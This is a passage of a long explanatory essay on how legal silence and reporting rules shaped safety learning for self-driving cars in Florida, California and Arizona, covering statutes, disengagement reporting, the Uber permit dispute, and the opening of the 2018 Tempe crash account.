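# How legal silence shaped safety learning in self-driving cars, drones and frontier AI

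## What legal silence is and how it could speed or slow safety learning

Legal silence means that no rule addresses a technology, so people may use it by default. Most new technologies start this way because legislatures seldom write rules for things they have not yet seen. Self-driving cars, small drones and large AI models all came into use in the United States before any law dealt with them specifically, when their makers knew least about how they fail. Safety learning means finding out how a system fails and then changing the system or its use so that the failure becomes rarer or milder. People disagree about whether legal silence helps or hinders this learning.

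The default rests on an old principle in common-law countries that a person may do whatever the law does not forbid. An official who wants to stop an activity has to point to a rule against it, and the person doing it needs no permit. The meaning of the silence is less clear, because lawmakers may have considered a technology and chosen to leave it alone, or they may never have heard of it. Thomas Hobbes held in *Leviathan* ("Of Civil Laws", Standard Ebooks edition) that long custom gains the force of law from the sovereign's will "signified by his silence". That inference is weak for a technology only a few years old.

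### Why self-driving cars were "probably legal"

In the early 2010s many Americans assumed that self-driving cars were illegal. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in a short post that Wikipedia described them as illegal on most public roads, and that a *New York Times* op-ed had declared them illegal in all 50 states. Smith objected that "an invention is not illegal simply because it is new". He examined the question in a study of about 100 pages, *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2014), which first appeared as a working paper in 2012 and became a law review article two years later. In it, he checked whether a treaty, the federal vehicle standards or any state's vehicle code forbids a computer to steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle on public roads without human input in real time.

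Much of the answer depends on what counts as driving. *The SDVs Are Coming!* (Peck, Fatehi and colleagues, 2015) summarises Smith's argument that driving is a hierarchy of tasks: choosing a destination, a route, a lane, then a speed and a distance from the car ahead. Only a very narrow definition limits driving to working the wheel and pedals. Under the broad definition, a person who sets the destination and leaves the rest to a computer may still be the driver the law requires.

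The treaty is the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which the United States ratified in 1950, according to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2012). Its Article 8 requires every vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. No state can override this, because a ratified treaty has the rank of a federal statute. Smith concluded that a car probably complies if a human is able to intervene. In the short post, Smith went further and argued that even a car with nobody at the wheel would probably comply if it drove at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human would, because it would then be under control regardless of who its legal driver was.

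Governments did not all accept that. In 2020, Smith's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* listed three competing readings of the driver requirement. Under the strictest, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver, so some automated driving breaks the treaty. A looser reading accepts a human who can set a destination or order the car to stop. The third reading is that the requirement does not apply to automated driving at all, because its drafters never contemplated it. An amendment could settle the matter, but two-thirds of the parties to the 1949 Convention must agree to it, and no amendment has ever passed.

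The work was easier at the federal level. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets US vehicle standards and can order recalls. Its standards cover only some features of a car, and carmakers certify their own vehicles without government approval before sale. Smith found nothing in the standards that generally prohibits automated vehicles, with the possible exception of one rule about emergency flashers. In *Congress’ automated driving bills are both more and less than they seem* (Robohub, 2017), Smith later counted seven ways a developer might put an automated car on the road under federal law. A developer could, for example, design it to fit the existing standards, or run a fleet inside a single state without certifying it at all. Smith described only one of the seven, the formal exemption from a standard, as approval in advance. Once a vehicle is on the road, NHTSA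 can still investigate it and seek a recall if it poses an unreasonable risk, even if it meets every standard.

State codes posed the most difficulty because they assume a licensed human who exercises judgment. New York requires a driver to keep one hand on the wheel, though, as Smith observed, it does not require the driver to steer with that hand. The District of Columbia requires "full time and attention". Rules on following distance may keep automated trucks from travelling in tight columns. Nearly every code requires drivers to be reasonable or prudent, and it was unclear how those words apply to a decision an engineer made months earlier. Still, none of the codes categorically banned automated driving. Peck and colleagues reviewed Minnesota's laws in the same way and reached the same conclusion.

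There are several reasons for the word "probably". No court had ruled, and until legislators, regulators or judges settle the matter, "any answer is necessarily a guess", Smith wrote in a passage quoted in Legally Sociable's *A summary* (2013). Smith also told a reporter in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who’s at the Wheel?* that a state that likes automated driving will find that its laws already allow it, while a hostile state will find the opposite. Enforcement is uncertain too, because a police officer who sees a driver with no hands on the wheel may decide that this is reckless and write a ticket, as Smith pointed out in Stanford CIS's *Hands-Free Cars Take Wheel, and Law Isn’t Stopping Them*.

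Smith's finding that no text forbids automated driving is more reliable than the forecast of how courts would rule, because anyone can check the finding by reading the texts. The forecast relies on Smith's starting presumption that automated driving is legal. It has still held up reasonably well. Ten years after the working paper, *Understanding AV Regulation* (2022) still called the question unsettled and legality probable.

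### Four legal positions

In Smith's view, the first states to pass laws on automated vehicles, Nevada, Florida and California, had added requirements to an activity that was already lawful, rather than legalising it. This surprised people at the time. Nevada required both the car and its operator to register specially with the state. In neighbouring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, a company needed no such registration.

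Arizona then had *plain silence*, meaning no rule and no official word about the lack of one. Plain silence has become less common. Nolo's *Who Is Liable in a Self-Driving Car Crash?* cites a count by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. As of July 2025, 36 states and the District of Columbia had laws on some aspect of testing or operating autonomous vehicles, which left fourteen states without one.

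*Declared silence* is a statute or official statement that existing law does not prohibit a technology, issued without detailed rules for it. Florida and California each wrote such a finding into a statute in 2012, then treated testing quite differently. The declaration changes little in strict law, but it removes doubt about whether the technology is legal, which matters to a company lawyer, an investor or a police officer. It also shows the public that lawmakers have noticed the technology.

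A third position is a *law that forbids a regulator to make rules*. In 2012 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aircraft and airspace, from making rules for hobbyists' model aircraft. After a bad accident, an agency under this kind of prohibition must wait for the legislature, while one facing plain or declared silence can respond with a new rule. Companies and users know this, so they no longer face a threat of regulation that might have kept them careful.

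The last case is the *ban that rests on policy and not on a rule*. During the same years, the FAA treated most commercial drone flights as forbidden, relying on policy statements instead of a regulation. A lawyer may regard such a ban as legal silence, but operators still risk a penalty, so they have good reason to avoid drawing attention to their flights. When a flight goes wrong, an operator who reported the failure would also be admitting to a forbidden flight.

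Law still applies in all four cases. People injured by a car can sue, and a regulator that sets no safety requirement in advance leaves judges and juries to decide afterward what counted as reasonable care.

### From a failure to a change

We can compare these positions by breaking safety learning into steps, with some information lost at each one. The first is *exposure*, the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as miles driven, flights made or model queries answered. During that use, failures *occur*, including near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Someone has to *record* them. The firm may then *share* the record with outsiders. Finally, someone has to *change* the product, the way people use it, or the rules.

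This is a bookkeeping device, not an established or validated measure. The steps are less tidy in practice because changing the product alters the failures that come next. The device is useful for showing where a legal position could help or do harm. Writers on AI safety similarly separate recording from learning. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), collecting incident information does not in itself produce learning or reduce risk. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends easy channels for reporting near misses, protection for staff who raise problems, and fixed routines for turning field observations into new tests, altered interfaces and better operator guidance. Both works argue for their recommendations but do not measure the effect of following them.

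The following numbers are invented. Regime A lets a firm drive freely and requires little reporting, while Regime B restricts driving and requires the firm to report.

| Invented example | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 2 million |
| Informative failures | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of failures passed to outsiders | 2% | 50% |
| Public lessons | 20 | 100 |
| Lessons open to the firm itself | 1,000 | 200 |

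The cars are equally good in both regimes, with one informative failure every 10,000 miles. Regime A has five times as much driving as regime B but produces only a fifth as many public lessons. It would match B if its firm shared 10 percent of its failures. However, the firm in A has 1,000 failures to study, compared with 200 for the firm in B, so A's firm looks more likely to have the better car soon.

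Private learning stays inside the firm that had the failure, while public learning reaches rivals, regulators and researchers. How much this difference matters to firms depends on how many of them there are. If five equal firms divide the miles in each regime, and every shared lesson reaches all of them, each firm in A knows of 216 failures, 200 of its own and 16 from rivals. Each firm in B knows of 120, 40 of its own and 80 from rivals. With eleven firms, each knows of about 109 failures in either regime, and with more than eleven, firms in B know of more. On these numbers, firms in a concentrated industry can learn a good deal in secret, but those in a crowded one depend on sharing. Regulators and researchers run no fleets, so they get only the shared lessons, 20 in A and 100 in B, regardless of the number of firms.

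The example overstates how much firms learn under both regimes. It assumes that firms record every failure they meet, and it counts the lessons they hold, not the ones they act on. The firm in A might hold 1,000 lessons and act on none. The example also treats all lessons as equal, though the thousandth failure will often repeat an earlier one, and firms learn less from a bare crash form than from a sensor log.

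*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the official American crash reports for automated vehicles as text documents with too little detail to guide a safer design. The researchers interviewed twelve employees of autonomous vehicle companies who work with crash and near-crash data, and asked why companies share so little of it. One reason was that the data reveal how a company builds and improves its machine-learning models. Such datasets are costly to assemble, and sharing them is political even between teams in the same company. The interviewees also saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than a public good. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that a lack of reasons to share is a bigger obstacle than a lack of tools for sharing. Twelve people are a small sample, and the interviews don't prove that legal silence made the companies secretive,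 since reporting duties already applied to some of their work. The findings do fit the paper's wider observation that companies rarely share more than the law requires.

### Two hypotheses

The *experience hypothesis* holds that freedom speeds safety learning because it brings experience sooner. Some failures appear only on real roads, so a rule that keeps cars off them also postpones the discovery of those failures. A rule written before that experience may also address the wrong problem. Smith made this criticism of several state schemes in Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*, saying that specific legal frameworks make the rules more onerous and "are probably looking at the wrong things regardless". Peck and colleagues report that NHTSA discouraged states from heavy regulation in 2013 for fear of slowing or halting the technology. Road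 crashes killed 33,561 people in America in 2012, so delay would mean more deaths if automated cars turn out to be safer than human drivers. However, IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* warns that more automation does not guarantee more safety. Supporters of freedom can add that firms have their own reasons to fix dangerous products, such as lawsuits, recalls and the loss of customers.

On the *incentive hypothesis*, legal freedom slows safety learning because it removes the reasons to record failures, share them and act on them. Records cost money and can be used in court, and sharing them helps competitors. A firm that doesn't have to report its failures may reasonably record and share little, and outsiders then learn almost nothing from its extra miles. This lack of evidence can also persist if lawmakers wait for evidence of harm before they act and the companies hold that evidence. *Pitfalls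 of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) treats selective disclosure as a source of bias in what the public knows about AI, and argues that a lack of evidence can itself be a reason to pass laws designed to produce it.

Liability complicates both accounts because the prospect of a lawsuit gives a firm a motive both to repair a fault and to keep quiet about it. Aviation deals with this partly by keeping incident reports separate from the assignment of blame. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to do the same for AI incidents and to set up independent investigators. It notes that the aviation system accepts that some failures will occur but invests heavily in learning from each one.

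Both hypotheses could be true, because they concern different steps. Freedom might lead firms to encounter more failures while reducing the share that anyone else hears about. A legislature could also combine regimes A and B by allowing unlimited driving while requiring a full record of every crash. In the invented example, this would give A's miles with B's sharing, producing 500 public lessons.

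One way evidence could separate the hypotheses is by showing whether the law was limiting exposure in the first place. In Robohub's *Deploying automated vehicles*, Smith recalled a 2013 radio programme on which a reporter announced that driverless cars were ready. Smith answered that nobody had designed the research vehicles to drive unsupervised in all conditions at a reasonable risk, or shown that they could. Where engineering is the bottleneck, a permissive law adds few miles, and the experience hypothesis is much weaker.

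A new reporting duty offers another test. If the incentive hypothesis is right, the duty should reveal failures that companies had known about but kept private, and the amount of testing should hardly fall. The experience hypothesis predicts that testing will shrink or move elsewhere, and that engineers will learn little new from the reports. It is also useful to measure how long companies take to fix a failure and whether the same failure later occurs at a rival, which would suggest that the rival had not learned from the first case.

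Comparing strict states with lenient ones can mislead, because companies choose where to test and states with a lot of testing are more likely to pass laws about it. Any difference may reflect the companies' choices more than the law's effects. Counts of reports are also ambiguous, because they rise both when there are more failures and when companies report more openly. The most useful cases are those in which the same company worked under two legal positions at once, or in which investigators later compared a company's internal records with its public statements.

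## Florida and California in 2012: one legal finding, two ways of testing

Google drove automated cars on California's public roads before any state had a law about them. When the company announced the project in October 2010, its cars had covered 140,000 miles on major roads in the state, according to the Associated Press article *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010). Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, wrote that a backup driver always sat behind the wheel to monitor the software. California had no rules for automated cars, so Google chose that precaution itself.

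The public knew of a single accident. IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Autonomous Car Takes To The Streets* reported that someone had rear-ended a Google car at a red light and, perhaps jokingly, called this conclusive proof that robots drive more safely than people.

A less flattering account appeared eight years later, in a *New Yorker* investigation by Charles Duhigg. The Truth About Cars' *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries* (2018) retells its account of a 2011 freeway accident. A Google Prius carrying the engineer Anthony Levandowski and a colleague named Taylor drove on, leaving a damaged Camry behind. They did not go back to check on the other driver, and nobody told the police that a self-driving algorithm had contributed to the accident. Former Google executives said the company had recorded more than a dozen accidents, at least three of them serious. Salon (2018), covering the same investigation,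 adds claims that Google never publicly reported several crashes and that Levandowski took cars on "forbidden routes" that the software had not been trained for.

Both accounts are based on one investigation, which relied partly on former executives. The accidents may have happened after Google's 2010 announcement, so they don't prove that the company misstated its record then. They do fit the incentive hypothesis, because Google could study these failures while the police, lawmakers and rival firms had little chance to.

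Nevada passed the first state law on automated cars in June 2011. In the Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2012), legislative staff called Nevada the only jurisdiction in the world where such cars were legal on public roads, but Smith's legal study concluded that they were probably legal already. Nevada's conditions on testing included two licensed drivers in each car and red licence plates, according to *An Attempt To Control What Controls Itself*, a 2019 article on Florida's law by Evan Dahdah, then a law student.

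### The same finding in two statutes

Florida and California started from the opposite assumption to Nevada's. In February 2012, while the two states' bills were still pending, Smith wrote in *Autonomous Driving Bill Introduced in California (Plus Other State Developments)* that they shared an "autonomous-driving-is-already-legal approach".

Florida's House passed its bill by 112 votes to 0, and the governor approved it in April. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 1207* (2012) states that Florida "does not prohibit or specifically regulate" automated driving on public roads, whether in tests or in ordinary use. California's governor signed the California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) in September. It finds that the state "presently does not prohibit or specifically regulate the operation of autonomous vehicles".

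The legal position looked muddled at the time. The Florida staff analysis told legislators that only Nevada allowed automated cars, and a few lines later summarised the finding that Florida did not prohibit them.

The California legislature also declared that companies had operated autonomous vehicles "safely on public roads in the state in recent years". The governor signed that statement into law the year after the freeway accident involving the Google Prius. California had no crash-reporting requirement for automated vehicles until 2014, so lawmakers in 2012 had little evidence beyond what the companies chose to disclose, and not enough to judge whether legal silence was working.

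The two acts differ in what follows the finding.

| | Florida, HB 1207 | California, SB 1298 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test | People chosen by the technology's maker | People chosen by the technology's maker |
| Human backup | A person on board who can monitor and intervene | A licensed driver in the driver's seat who can take over immediately |
| Insurance or equivalent | $5 million | $5 million |
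| Use outside testing | Any licensed driver may use autonomous mode | Forbidden until the state approves an application |
| Sensor data from crashes | No requirement | Approved vehicles must store the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must survive for three years |
| Task for the state agency | One report by February 2014 | Detailed rules by January 2015 |

Florida's act also required the car to have a control for switching the technology on and off, a light or other sign that it was active, and a warning for the operator if it failed. The act protected the original carmaker from lawsuits over defects that another company introduced when it converted the car. But it did not require testers to record or report failures. Of the steps from a failure to a change, Florida had set conditions on exposure and left recording and sharing to the companies.

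California's act made its declaration but left the existing freedom to operate in place only until 120 days after the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its rules. Companies could keep driving while officials wrote the rules, and both knew that the open period would end. This addresses one concern behind the experience hypothesis, that testing would have to stop, but not the worry that officials would write the wrong rules.

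### Florida's report and the law of 2016

The Florida agency delivered its report in February 2014, two days before the deadline. Dahdah recounts that it was seven pages long and proposed no change to the law. The agency compared Florida's provisions with eight NHTSA recommendations and found that Florida satisfied four of them. It also considered the distinctive plates that other states required on test cars, but noted that Florida already had more than 200 specialty plates, so another might not help people identify the cars.

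The agency reasoned that detailed policies "may not be feasible at this time". This reasonable argument is close to what supporters of the experience hypothesis would say, but waiting is useful only if somebody gathers experience in the meantime. The agency based its report on federal recommendations and other states' laws, and the 2012 act had not provided it with any test records.

The report also left one ambiguity in the law unresolved. One provision allowed anyone with a driving licence to operate an automated vehicle, even from outside it, while another allowed only designated people to conduct tests and required a human on board. The agency treated the law as covering only tests, but Dahdah argues that the text was broader.

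In 2016 Florida's legislature removed the testing provisions. Jeff Brandes, who sponsored the 2012 bill, wrote the new bill with help from Audi and Google, and it passed unanimously, according to Florida Trend's *Autonomous vehicles in Florida*. The new law ended the requirement for a backup driver and permitted use beyond testing. A car needed a remote operator who could be alerted to a technical failure, and it had to be able to stop itself in an emergency. Florida has since loosened its terms further. Under the Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing*, a fully autonomous vehicle needs no licensed human operator, the driving system counts as the operator, and cities and counties may not add requirements.

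### How California's permits worked

The DMV issued rules for testing with a human driver in 2014. In April 2018 it added rules for testing without a human driver and for deployment, meaning service to the public. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, describes the resulting system.

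A company first applied for a testing permit, with proof of its $5 million cover, and then had to train its test drivers. Each driver needed three years' driving experience, no more than one penalty point, no drink-driving offence in the past ten years, and no record of causing a crash that killed or seriously injured someone. These conditions matter because the human driver is the main protection for other road users while the software is still poor.

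Once the cars were on the road, the company had to report a collision to the DMV within ten days. It also had to keep data on every disengagement, meaning a moment in testing when automated driving ends and a human takes over, and file a yearly summary covering December to November. For each disengagement, the summary gave the type of road, whether a driver was on board, who or what ended the automated driving, and a plain-language description of the cause. The company also reported how many miles each test vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month.

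These duties produced a public record of how much testing companies did. According to the Assembly's paper, permit holders' vehicles covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, almost half of them with no driver. Thirty-six companies held a permit to test with a driver in 2026, down from a peak of 58, and six had received a permit for driverless testing.

The DMV could suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke the rules, but had no smaller penalty. It took action against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. The company reported the crash, and the DMV quickly withdrew its permit. NHTSA investigators then found that the driving system had shut itself down less than 2.5 seconds before the impact. A diagnostic check had misread a harmless rounding difference between two numbers as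 a sign that the car was in the wrong place. Pony.ai corrected the code, and a recall notice for three vehicles made the fault public.

Any rival could read that notice and check its own software for the same mistake. The useful detail came from the federal investigation that followed a crash report. A yearly count of disengagements would have shown only that the system had switched off. There was also a downside. Pony.ai regained its permit, lost it again over problems with its test drivers, regained it once more, and later moved its operations out of California. It now operates in China.

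The reporting duties applied only to cars on a testing permit, so a company that moved on to a deployment permit no longer owed the DMV collision or disengagement reports for those cars. Companies still sent in crash data, and from 2021 a federal order required it. The California Legislature's *AB 3061*, a bill of the 2023–2024 session, would have extended both kinds of report to deployed cars from July 2025, but those cars remained exempt until the DMV changed its own rules in 2026.

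### What counts as a disengagement

The California Code of Regulations, under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode in one of two situations. The first is when the company's equipment or staff detect a failure of the technology. The second is when "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to take immediate manual control or, in a car without a driver, when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires the deactivation.

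The word "requires" leaves a lot to the company's judgment. In a hypothetical example, two firms drive the same car along the same 100 miles, and the same things happen on both drives.

| What happens on the drive | Firm A counts it | Firm B counts it |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects a sensor fault and hands over to the driver | Yes | Yes |
| The driver brakes for a cyclist, and a later simulation shows that the car would have stopped anyway | Yes | No |
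| The driver takes over before some confusing roadworks, as a precaution | Yes | No |
| The driver takes over because an ambulance is approaching | Yes | No |
| The driver takes over to park at the depot | No | No |
| Miles per disengagement | 25 | 100 |

Firm B looks four times as good as Firm A, but it may not have lied. If the car would have stopped for the cyclist, safe operation arguably did not require the driver to act. But that conclusion depends on the accuracy of the company's simulator, which outsiders cannot check.

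The California DMV set out to fix the problem that the simulated cyclist illustrates. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), it proposed that companies report all disengagements, including those they later judged unnecessary, whether or not their simulations predicted a crash. It wanted standard categories so that companies would report consistently.

Even the department described the old duty inconsistently. A year later, the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) said that the former rule had covered any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". The text of the rule is narrower. A company that followed the department's later description would have reached a count like Firm A's or higher, while one that followed the text closely could have reached a count like Firm B's.

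### Miles per disengagement as a measure of safety

Ranking companies by their reported miles per disengagement is unreliable, partly because of inconsistent counting.

The choice of route also affects the average number of miles per disengagement. Suppose a car needs a human to take over once every 1,000 miles on freeways and once every 50 miles downtown. If nine-tenths of its miles are on freeways, it will average about 345 miles per disengagement. If nine-tenths are downtown, the same car and software will average about 55. Readers of the yearly reports could not correct for this, because companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but did not have to break down their total mileage by type of road.

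The timing of takeovers also affects the figure. A test driver who met ten doubtful situations in 1,000 miles and took over every time would record 100 miles per disengagement. A bolder driver who waited to see what the car would do might find that it coped with eight of the ten. That driver would take over only twice and record 500 miles per disengagement, but would have less time to prevent a crash in those two cases. A company that presses its drivers to improve the figure could therefore make its testing more dangerous while appearing safer.

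Waiting before taking over has a legitimate purpose, since it shows engineers what the car would have done. A cautious company can learn some of this by taking over early and simulating the rest of the scene. The problem is publishing a number that improves with late takeovers and doesn't measure how close the car came to hitting someone.

The figure can also penalise the most informative testing. A company that sends its cars into heavy rain or crowded streets to look for weaknesses will find more of them per mile than one repeating an easy loop, so it may rank lower even if it learns faster. Once a company removes the human driver, the measure loses most of its meaning because nobody is in the seat to take over.

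These arguments about incentives do not show how often companies gave in to them. The yearly summaries cannot show this either, because they list takeovers but not the times a driver held back from taking over.

The main defence of the disengagement reports is that for years the public had no other regular record of failures that stopped short of a crash. Florida required nothing comparable, and the federal crash-reporting order came only in 2021. The reports also gave officials a reason to question companies. In 2025 the DMV defended them as a source of information about the conditions that automated cars handled poorly, and said it used them in conversations with companies about development and repairs. Much of the criticism above is weaker when officials use a report this way, to start asking about one company's cars rather than to compare companies. The monthly mileage was useful in any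 case, because crash counts are hard to interpret without it.

California's collision reports supported at least one finding that no single accident could have revealed. *Analysis of pre-crash scenarios and contributing factors for autonomous vehicle crashes at intersections*, a study in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*, used the crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. According to the California State Assembly, 58 percent of them were rear-end collisions. Google's first publicly known accident was also a rear-end collision, and it looked like simple carelessness by the driver behind. When more than half of several years' crashes follow the same pattern, automated cars may be braking in ways that human drivers do not expect. The percentage alone does not prove this, because a car that stops correctly can also be hit from behind.

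### The rules of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the DMV proposed to strengthen disengagement reporting. Companies would file monthly instead of yearly and use common categories, with exceptions for planned tests and for cars reaching the edge of their permitted area. The final rules, which took effect from 28 April 2026, abolished disengagement reports.

The California DMV reversed its position during public consultation. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), published in December, it accepted comments asking it to replace disengagements with a narrower category of system failures. Its final statement describes the industry as "collectively opposed" to expanding the old reports. Companies argued that test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons that reveal little about safety. The department, which a year earlier had planned to collect the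 reports twelve times as often, agreed and concluded that they had not provided "meaningful safety insights".

A reportable system failure is now a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. When a test driver takes over because of one, the company must report the time, the place and the underlying cause. Takeovers prompted by an ambulance or roadworks no longer count, so the remaining entries are probably more serious on average.

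The new definition may also exclude some failures worth knowing about. Suppose every component works, but the software misjudges a cyclist's path and the driver grabs the wheel. The old definition counted this as a disengagement if safety required the takeover. Under the new one, the company has to decide whether a bad judgment by working software is a malfunction or degradation, and two companies could still decide differently. For a machine-learning system, such errors may be the ones that rivals most need to hear about.

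The DMV added other measures that depend less on anyone's judgment. Companies must report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. Until then, the department had learned of these stoppages through social media and the news. Disengagement reports captured them poorly because, as the department noted in 2025, a driving system can remain engaged while the car is stuck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more.

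Hard braking during testing is also reportable if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, and is on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A computer can pick out these events from the car's log, so two firms should count them the same way. But engineers could distort the count by tuning a car to brake just below the threshold. The speed limit condition also excludes many city streets, where pedestrians are most likely to be in the car's path.

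An earlier draft would have required companies applying to change a driverless permit to explain what caused each hard-braking event and what they did about it. The department dropped both explanations to save labour, but kept the power to ask about particular incidents. It thereby gave up a routine record of whether companies act on what they find, which is the last step of safety learning and the hardest for outsiders to see.

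Much of the older system remains, including the testing permit and the trained driver. Crash and mileage reports now cover deployed cars as well as test cars, which closes the reporting gap that had opened when a company began serving the public. Mileage reports are now monthly. Crash reports now follow the federal format, and California will keep requiring them if the federal government cancels its own order.

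Companies must now also progress in stages. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists thresholds of 50,000 miles of testing per phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. An applicant for driverless testing must describe its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The company does not have to submit all the supporting evidence, and outside experts who review the case for the DMV must keep trade secrets confidential. The regulator may learn a good deal from this process, but competitors and independent researchers will learn much less.

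Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the new framework more rigorous on permits, reporting and enforcement. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, area or hours without taking away its permit. That could make companies more candid, if admitting a fault means a few weeks of restricted driving instead of the loss of the whole business. Other new tools still depend on the company's honesty. Police officers can issue a notice when an automated car breaks a traffic law, but they leave it in the car and the company must forward it to the DMV. According to the Assembly's paper, the police need not send a copy, and the notice carries no specified penalty.

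### Whether Florida's freedom attracted testing

Florida's politicians wanted their permissive law to bring in research and jobs. After a ten-mile ride in an automated Audi in 2014, Governor Rick Scott said he hoped everyone working on the technology would move to Florida. When Uber left California in December 2016 after a dispute with regulators, Brandes used Twitter to invite the company to Florida, promising "no permit required".

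Florida's law had modest results. In about 2017, Florida Trend found test projects around the state and credited the law with at least some of them. But most basic research stayed at or near the companies' headquarters in California and Michigan. Florida Trend classed Michigan's law as permissive, like Florida's, and California's as restrictive. Research stayed in both states despite their different laws, which suggests that the location of engineers and offices mattered more than how permissive the law was.

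Florida did not require a permit for automated cars, but Uber had no test cars there. Its director of public affairs said the company would not consider testing in Florida until the state legalised ordinary ride-hailing everywhere, because several counties still had rules that Uber disliked.

Several of Florida's best-known projects also had little to do with the freedom to test on public roads. A $17 million federal contract in Tampa paid to equip about 1,800 cars, trucks, buses and pedestrians to exchange warnings by radio, a different technology from automated driving. Another was a closed test track in Polk County. Dahdah adds that the state had to finish its 2014 report before it could attract federal grants and private investment on any scale, so the law's early years may understate its eventual effect.

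Later crash figures are consistent with Florida Trend's report. According to the Assembly's paper, companies have reported to NHTSA 1,352 automated-vehicle crashes in California since 2021, 435 in Arizona, 237 in Texas and fewer than 100 in every other state, including Florida. Crash counts are an imperfect measure of miles driven because they also depend on how safe the cars are and how difficult the roads are. Even so, California's total is more than thirteen times Florida's highest possible total, and a difference in safety is unlikely to explain most of that gap. California kept the largest share of the activity despite requiring permits and reports. Given the figures for Arizona and Texas, permissive law may still help a state that has other attractions.

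Heavy trucks are the clearest case in which California's law did restrict testing. Until April 2026 the state barred automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds from public roads, so companies had to test them elsewhere. Under the new rules, a truck company needs 500,000 test miles with a driver before it can apply to remove the driver, and up to 400,000 of those miles can come from other states if the driving conditions are comparable.

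## Arizona and the fatal Uber test crash of 2018

Arizona invited companies to test automated cars without passing a law about them. Governor Doug Ducey instead issued an executive order in August 2015 that directed state agencies to "undertake any steps necessary to support" testing. Securing America's Future Energy, a group that favours the technology, quotes that passage approvingly. The Department of Energy's summary, *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, lists one main condition, that a person with a driving licence had to monitor and operate each car. That person did not have to be in the car. The order contained no reporting requirements, as CBS News noted in *Emails reveal Uber's cozy relationship with Arizona governor*.

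The order also set up the Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee. The committee's *Minutes* (2016) show that it first met on 15 August 2016, almost a year after the order. Kevin Biesty, a member from the state transportation department, said the committee was looking for ways to advance the technology and to get rid of any regulation that could get in the way, according to Fronteras Desk's *Arizona Self-Driving Cars Oversight Committee Aims To Get Ahead Of Technology*.

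In December 2016 the Arizona Department of Transportation declared in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that "nothing in state law prevents testing autonomous vehicles". By then Arizona had moved from simply having no law against testing to publicly saying so. Unlike California in 2012, it set no deadline for detailed rules.

### Uber's dispute with California

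The department issued its statement because Uber had just entered a dispute with California over a testing permit. On 14 December 2016 the company launched automated Volvos in San Francisco without the state's $150 permit, which twenty other companies already had. Anthony Levandowski, the engineer in the Google car's 2011 freeway accident and by then a vice president at Uber, defended the decision to reporters. California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one able to drive without a person's active control or monitoring. According to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016), Levandowski argued that Uber's cars needed constant monitoring and were therefore comparable to ordinary cars with driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

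This argument would have defeated most of the permit's purpose. California had designed it for test cars with a trained driver ready to take over, and a prototype needs such a driver because it cannot yet drive unmonitored. Levandowski denied that Uber was trying to avoid the accident reports that came with a permit. He said that disclosure was important for building trust, but that the regulation did not apply to Uber.

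The California DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars a week after the launch. Kokalitcheva (2016) reported that Uber loaded its cars onto trucks the next morning and sent them to Arizona, thanking Governor Ducey for his support. Emails from the governor's office show that Uber had already been testing on Arizona's public roads since August 2016. CBS News reported that Uber had begun without informing the public, while the governor's spokesman called allegations of secret testing "100 percent false". Either way, the governor's order did not require Uber to announce its tests.

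Three months later, Uber gave in to California and received a permit for two cars in March 2017, according to Fortune's *Uber Gets Permit to Bring Self-Driving Cars Back to California* (2017). The 16 cars stayed in Arizona, where Uber operated under declared silence.

### The crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes, but cannot impose them. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor and camera records.

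At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber Volvo was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route in Tempe, near Phoenix. It was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. Tests later found a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment.

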